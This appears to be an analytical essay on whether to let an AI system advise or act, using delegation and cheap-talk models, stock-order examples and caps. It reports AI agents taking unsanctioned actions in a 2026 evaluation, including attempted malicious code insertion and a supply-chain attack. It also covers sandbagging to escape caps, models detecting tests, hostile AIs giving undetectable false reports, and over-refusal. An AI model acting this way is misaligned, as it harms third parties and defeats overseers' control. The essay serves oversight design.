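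Such a sender could communicate richly for reasons other than honesty. A Q-learner needs a finite list of states, and even a fully strategic agent tells the truth when the states are far enough apart. The random messages the algorithm sends while exploring may also matter, since the right kind of noise can make communication more informative, as it does with a mediator. What the algorithm learns also depends on how the principal responds. If she simply follows each report, the most rewarding report is the one closest to x + b, and the decisions are the same as under delegation.

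An adviser's reports can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to steering the decision. Random misjudgments, like the unobserved factors discussed earlier, usually do the principal the same harm whoever decides, but flattery can make delegation the better choice. Suppose the investor has mentioned that she thinks 50% is right, and the firm moves every report a fifth of the way towards that figure, so that it says 82% when 90% is right. If she takes the reports at face value, her expected loss is 0.2²/12, or about 0.0033. If a firm with a bias of 0.05 flatters only in its reports, letting it decide would give her a smaller expected loss of 0.05², or 0.0025.

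If she knows how strongly the firm leans towards her opinion, she can reverse the adjustment exactly. She can also prevent it by keeping her opinion to herself. Neither of these easy remedies works against strategic vagueness, because the message in a partition equilibrium omits the detail, and no correction can recover it.

The advisers in these experiments were people or, in one case, a simple learning algorithm, so the figures can't be applied to language models. To make the same comparison for a language model, an experimenter would have to measure how far its actions depart from the principal's ideal when it decides, and how unpredictably its reports depart from the truth when it advises.

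## Choosing between an AI that advises and an AI that acts

An AI system that can recommend a decision can often carry it out, so whoever deploys one faces the same choice as an investor who can either ask for advice or sign a mandate. Recent models of that choice mostly drop the assumption that the principal knows the agent's bias. The distribution of the bias then matters a good deal, because a small bias in every case and a large bias in a few cases can cause the same expected loss under delegation but very different losses under advice.

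### Delegation models applied to AI

Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans asked in 2020 whether a principal should give authority to a human or to an AI. In their model, the AI's choices were better aligned than the human's, and the difficulty was keeping the human motivated to learn about the options. In more recent work, the concern is the AI's alignment instead.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers an AI that is either fully aligned or hostile, and a designer who can't tell which. Suppose 40% of patients need a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1 and treating one who doesn't is worth −1, so without more information the designer treats nobody and gets zero. She then gives the AI an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how the attribute relates to need. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients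 who need treatment and the AI reports this, so she gains 0.4 per patient. At worst, nobody in the larger group needs treatment, but a hostile AI reports that two thirds of them do. She can't detect the lie because it agrees with the known average of 40%, so she treats the whole group and loses 0.6 per patient. If she weighs only these two extremes, she should consult the AI only if she puts more than 60% of the weight on the good one.

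In this model, the designer protects herself by limiting how many patients the AI can affect. If 25% of a population needs treatment and the AI sees only an attribute that singles out 1% of the population, then at most 1% can wrongly receive treatment. Although the AI never acts, its advice is as dangerous as delegation within the same limits, because the designer acts on any report she can't refute.

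*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) models a principal who is uncertain about an AI's values, accuracy and reach (the options and problems it has access to). In the model, the principal would delegate every possible decision only if they regarded the AI as almost perfectly aligned. Delegating particular tasks requires much less confidence in its alignment, because better information or wider reach can make up for some misalignment.

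In one of their examples, Alice may open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. On her own she opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob can first rule out one of the values that the box doesn't contain. If he had her interests, he would raise her average to 2.33. But his own payoff from opening is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers, with equal probability, and if he decides she gets only 1.92. (The scores printed in the paper leave out two of Bob's gains and so exaggerate the gap, but the ranking is right.)

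This compares delegation with deciding alone, but Alice could also ask Bob for a recommendation. When he advises against opening, the box still contains 0.25 on average, so she opens it anyway and keeps her 2. This is the result of Garfagnini and colleagues for accept-or-reject decisions, in a case where the listener wouldn't follow the advice. So an argument that delegating to an AI is better than doing without one doesn't show that delegating is better than asking it for advice.

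Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study the model closest to the uniform-quadratic case in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. The state is uniform, loss is squared error, and the principal knows only the probability distribution of the AI's bias, b. Under full delegation, her expected loss is the average of b², which equals the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias. Bergemann, Koh and Morris derive the best limits on the AI's actions but do not consider advice, so the example below adds it.

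### An AI of unknown bias

A shop uses an AI system to order stock. The right order is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1,000 units, and only the AI knows it. The AI either places the order itself or recommends one to the manager. An error of 10 units costs £1, and the cost rises with the square of the error, so an error of 100 units costs £100. This is the standard example with all losses multiplied by 10,000.

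If the AI would always order 50 units too many and the manager knows it, she loses £25 per order by delegating and £159 by asking for advice. Without the AI, she would order 500 units and lose £833.

Now suppose the AI is biased towards ordering either 50 units too many or 50 too few, with equal probability, and the manager doesn't know which. Delegation still costs £25. Ottaviani shows that advice now does slightly better. In the equilibrium, the AI recommends the order it would have placed, except that it never recommends less than 50 or more than 950. When it recommends 400, the right order is 350 if the AI is biased upwards and 450 if it is biased downwards. These are equally likely, so the manager orders 400. An AI that is biased upwards recommends 950 whenever the right order is above 900. The right orders in that range average 950, so she follows that recommendation too.

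Her error is therefore b, except over a range of length 2b at one end, where her average squared error is (2b)²/12. The expected loss is

(1 − 2b)b² + 2b × (2b)²/12 = b² − (4/3)b³,

or £23.30. If she found out which way the AI leans, its advice would become vague and her loss would rise to £159, so she is better off not knowing.

This works only because the two directions balance. If the AI leans upwards 60% of the time, its average bias is 10 units. The manager then discounts its recommendations by about that much, which gives the AI a reason to exaggerate, and its advice becomes vague again. The expected loss from advice is now roughly twice that from delegation. As long as the possible biases are small compared with the range, uncertainty about them adds their variance to the loss whoever decides, so the choice comes down to the ordinary comparison, with the average bias in place of b.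 That fits Ottaviani's conjecture that Dessein's result survives some uncertainty around a positive bias. It is also compatible with the finding of Rush, Smirnov and Wait, in *Communication breakdown*, that such uncertainty can favor advice.

The laboratory game of Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof describes another kind of uncertainty, in which the agent usually has no bias at all. The manager and the worker agree with probability q, spread equally over three states. In the fourth, the worker's favourite project, C, gives the manager 10 points instead of the 120 from project A. The worker also recommends C in one of the states where they agree, and there it gives her 100 and A gives her nothing. A manager who hears "C" should follow the recommendation if

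100 × q/3 + 10(1 − q) > 120(1 − q),

which means q > 33/43, or about 77%. Above that level, advice and full delegation lead to the same decisions and the same payoffs. At q = 99%, about one recommendation of C in 34 is against her interests, and she is right to follow them all.

Suspicion helps the manager only when conflict is more common. When q is between 47% and 77%, there is an equilibrium in which she responds to a claim of C by choosing A four times in eleven. In the conflict state, the worker then expects (7/11) × 120 + (4/11) × 10 = 80 points from claiming C, the same as from the compromise project, B. So the worker sometimes settles for B, and the manager does better than under any form of delegation.

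A principal may also know nothing about the bias except its upper limit. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, assume that she doesn't know the distribution of the state either and wants the best guarantee. They find that she should plan as if the bias were always at its limit, which means treating a rare failure as if it happened every time. If the limit is 50 units, full delegation guarantees that the shop loses at most £25, and no rule does noticeably better. If it is 500 units, the best fixed rule guarantees only that the loss won't exceed £2,500, and the best randomized rule lowers that maximum to about £1,660.

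### Small in every case, or rarely large

Most public evidence about serious misbehavior suggests a bias that is usually absent and occasionally large. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a routine evaluation of their hacking abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents in the test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 instances of such behavior. At least 103 runs therefore contained none. The most serious case was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real software project. The test gave the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters, so these figures don't give a failure rate for ordinary use.

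In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants inside an AI lab, and found no confirmed case. Two of the models often refused to engage with some of the work, which leaves the principal worse off whether she wanted advice or action.

Other biases are small and persistent. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes personal AI agents that recommend more expensive products to users they infer to be wealthy, especially when the user asks them not to. The user can't easily know this bias, because it depends on what the agent has inferred about her. The paper doesn't assume that the agent has intentions. If the slant is just a stable feature of how the agent responds, a user who measured it could correct for it and lose nothing by asking for advice.

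In every model so far, an agent has the same bias when it advises as when it acts, which may not be true of an AI system. In October 2026, AISI published an analysis of why one AI model, Claude Mythos 5, pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on). A system that would carry out such an attack might still call it harmful if asked for its opinion first, in which case its advice would be better than its conduct. That would favor advice for a reason unrelated to vague messages, and it would be worth asking even an autonomous system to assess its plan before it starts.

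Rare failures are also hard to measure. A system that fails independently in 1% of cases still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row, so a clean record of that length can't rule out the failure rate used in the next example. It may be even weaker evidence if the AI can tell when it is being tested, and Bergemann and colleagues cite evidence that advanced models distinguish test transcripts from real use well above chance. One remedy is to make tests and real tasks indistinguishable. According to Fudenberg and Liang's summary of a 2024 paper by Chen and co-authors, a principal can reach her ideal outcome this way if the AI has imperfect recall and she can run enough tests, because a misaligned AI either slips up or behaves well to avoid detection.

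### The stock order with a rare failure

Suppose now that the shop's AI has no bias in 99 cases out of 100 and is biased towards ordering 500 units too many in the remaining one. The manager knows these odds but can't tell the cases apart. Under full delegation, each biased order costs her £2,500, so her expected loss is £25 per order, the same as with a constant bias of 50 units.

Advice is much better than before. A failing AI's preferred order is always at least 500 units, so it never recommends fewer, and the manager can trust any smaller number completely. Above 500, a few recommendations come from a failing AI, so the manager orders about 5 units less than recommended, which is 1% of 500. An unbiased AI would correct for this by exaggerating a little, so exact reports aren't credible in the upper half of the range. The AI reports intervals instead, and each is 20 units wider than the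 last, as it would be with a constant bias of 5. The highest message covers every order above about 858, and the manager responds to it by ordering 918.

Her expected loss is £19.40, of which less than £5 comes from the vague messages. The rest comes from the failures. Each now costs about £1,470 instead of £2,500, because she never orders more than 918 units, whatever the AI recommends.

The gap becomes very wide when the failure is larger. If the AI wants 2,000 units too many in one case in 100, full delegation costs the manager £400 per order, while advice costs her £27.50. A failing AI now always sends the highest message, so she can trust every exact number up to 909 and orders 909 whenever the AI reports anything higher. As the size of the failure increases further, her loss from delegation grows without limit, but her loss from advice doesn't change.

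The manager can also let the AI place the orders and cap them. For the first two rows of the table, the best cap follows from a formula of Bergemann and colleagues, which sets it at

1 − √(average of b²).

This is 950 units for both the constant bias of 50 and the rare bias of 500, because the average of b² is the same. They prove that, under a condition that holds in both rows, no menu of permitted sets does better than this single cap.

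| Bias of the AI | Full delegation | Advice | Cap of 1,000 | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units in every case | £25.00 | £159.30 | £24.20 | £23.30 |
| 500 units in 1 case of 100 | £25.00 | £19.40 | £16.70 | £15.80 |
| 2,000 units in 1 case of 100 | £400.00 | £27.50 | £33.30 | £27.50 |

A cap of 1,000 units never forbids the right order, and the manager can choose it without knowing anything about the AI. In the second row, this cap already does better than advice. Much of the apparent advantage of human judgment over full delegation comes just from knowing that some orders are absurd, and a simple limit can rule those orders out. In the third row, advice does exactly as well as the best cap, and the argument about copying an equilibrium implies that it can't do better.

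The constant bias shows the opposite pattern. A cap saves less than £2 because the losses are spread over ordinary orders that no cap can single out, and deciding for herself costs the manager money on every order. So before choosing, she needs to know both how large the average loss is and whether it comes from many small errors or a few large ones.

### When the AI does not know the answer

The example assumes that an unbiased AI orders the right amount, but an unbiased AI can still be wrong. Ottaviani models an adviser who sees the true state with probability t and otherwise sees an unrelated number, without being able to tell which. This is a fair description of a system that sometimes makes up a plausible answer. The adviser's best estimate lies between the number it sees and the average, so it varies over a range of width t instead of 1. A direct calculation shows that full delegation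 still beats advice when the bias is below 0.289t. Unreliable information alone therefore changes the comparison only slightly, because made-up answers do the same harm whether the AI or the manager acts on them.

This changes once the manager has information of her own. Suppose she can estimate the right order to within 100 units from last year's sales, and the AI is unbiased but one in 100 of its orders is a number unrelated to the right one. If she accepts every order, these errors cost her an average of £16.70 per order. If she checks each order and uses her own estimate whenever the AI's figure falls outside her range, the average cost drops to about 40p. Using her estimate alone would cost £33 per order, but it is accurate enough to catch most of the AI's mistakes.

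The check also works against the rare bias. An AI that wants 500 units too many can get her to order at most 100 more than her estimate, and the expected loss falls from £25 to about £1.30. A fixed cap can't do this, because an order of 700 units that would be absurd in one week may be right in another.

The strongest argument for keeping a person involved is that a manager can check the AI's advice against her own evidence. Garfagnini and colleagues likewise find that advice beats delegation when the principal has evidence of her own. But when a biased adviser is strategic, the decision-maker's own information can reduce what the adviser reveals, as Moreno de Barreda (2024) shows in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*. The manager's check is therefore most useful against errors the AI doesn't intend and biases large enough to notice.

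### Limits and vetoes in practice

A cap on stock orders is easy to enforce, because the supplier's system can reject anything above it. An agent that writes code or browses the internet has no list of permitted actions, so its limit is often an instruction. In the July incident, agents went beyond what their testers had approved. In the theory, a limited agent cannot take a forbidden action. The equivalent for an AI agent is withholding passwords, network access or money. Instructing the agent not to use them is closer to full delegation.

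A developer may want to grant more freedom to systems that pass certain tests. Bergemann and colleagues examine this with an AI that can hide its abilities but can't fake ones it lacks. If a lower score led to a looser cap, a capable AI would underperform on purpose, so the cap can only stay level or rise with measured ability. When more capable systems are also better aligned, the developer does as well as if she knew each system's ability and bias. When more capable systems are more biased, she would like to restrict them more tightly but can't, and testing gives her no advantage over setting the same cap for every system.

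Many organizations rely on human approval instead. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI support for managers' decisions. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers still approve every decision.

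This need not be carelessness. In Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's game, a manager with no information of her own should follow every recommendation once conflict is rare enough. But a person who approves whatever the AI proposes has effectively delegated fully, and she bears the £400 in the third row of the table, not the £27.50. Her approval protects her only if she has independent evidence, as in the example with last year's sales, or a rule for refusing extreme proposals. Software could apply such a rule for her.

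### Speed, neglect and reversal

The stock example leaves out the time it takes to ask the manager. In the second row of the table, advice saves £5.60 per order compared with full delegation, so the AI should act if waiting for the manager costs more than that. In the third row, waiting would have to cost more than £372. Advice may be impractical when a decision must be made in seconds, or thousands of times a day. The choice is then between limited delegation and not using the AI.

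It also assumes that the manager reads every recommendation and draws the right conclusion from it. Suppose she sometimes ignores the AI and orders 500 units. In the second row, ignoring one recommendation in 144 cancels the advantage of advice over full delegation, because each lapse costs her more than £800. In the third row, she could ignore almost half of the recommendations and still do better than by delegating. Misreading recommendations also reduces the advantage of advice. If she takes a slanted recommendation at face value, she gets the same outcome as delegating, and if she corrects for a slant that isn't there, she adds an error of her own. So when failures are rare and moderate, the case for autonomy depends largely on how people handle advice, which a shop can measure more easily than the AI's bias.

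However, a mistaken recommendation does no harm until someone acts on it. This protection matters less when the action can be undone. If the shop can cancel orders for a day and an evening review catches nine failures in ten, the expected loss from full delegation in the third row falls from £400 to £40, and nobody has to wait for approval. Reversible decisions are therefore good candidates for letting the AI act first and checking afterwards. If an action is final, the review has to come first. Squared loss also tends to describe irreversible harms poorly, as with the missed tax payment in the cliff example, and in such cases even a small bias in the wrong direction can make full delegation a mistake.

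All of these models omit some considerations. They treat each decision separately, but many shops may use the same AI, so a failure expected once in 100 orders could happen at all of them in the same week. They assume the principal's knowledge is fixed, but a manager who never makes decisions may lose the ability to notice an absurd order. They also count only the principal's losses, although others can be harmed, such as the people whose software project the agents attacked in July, who had no say in how much freedom the agents were given.
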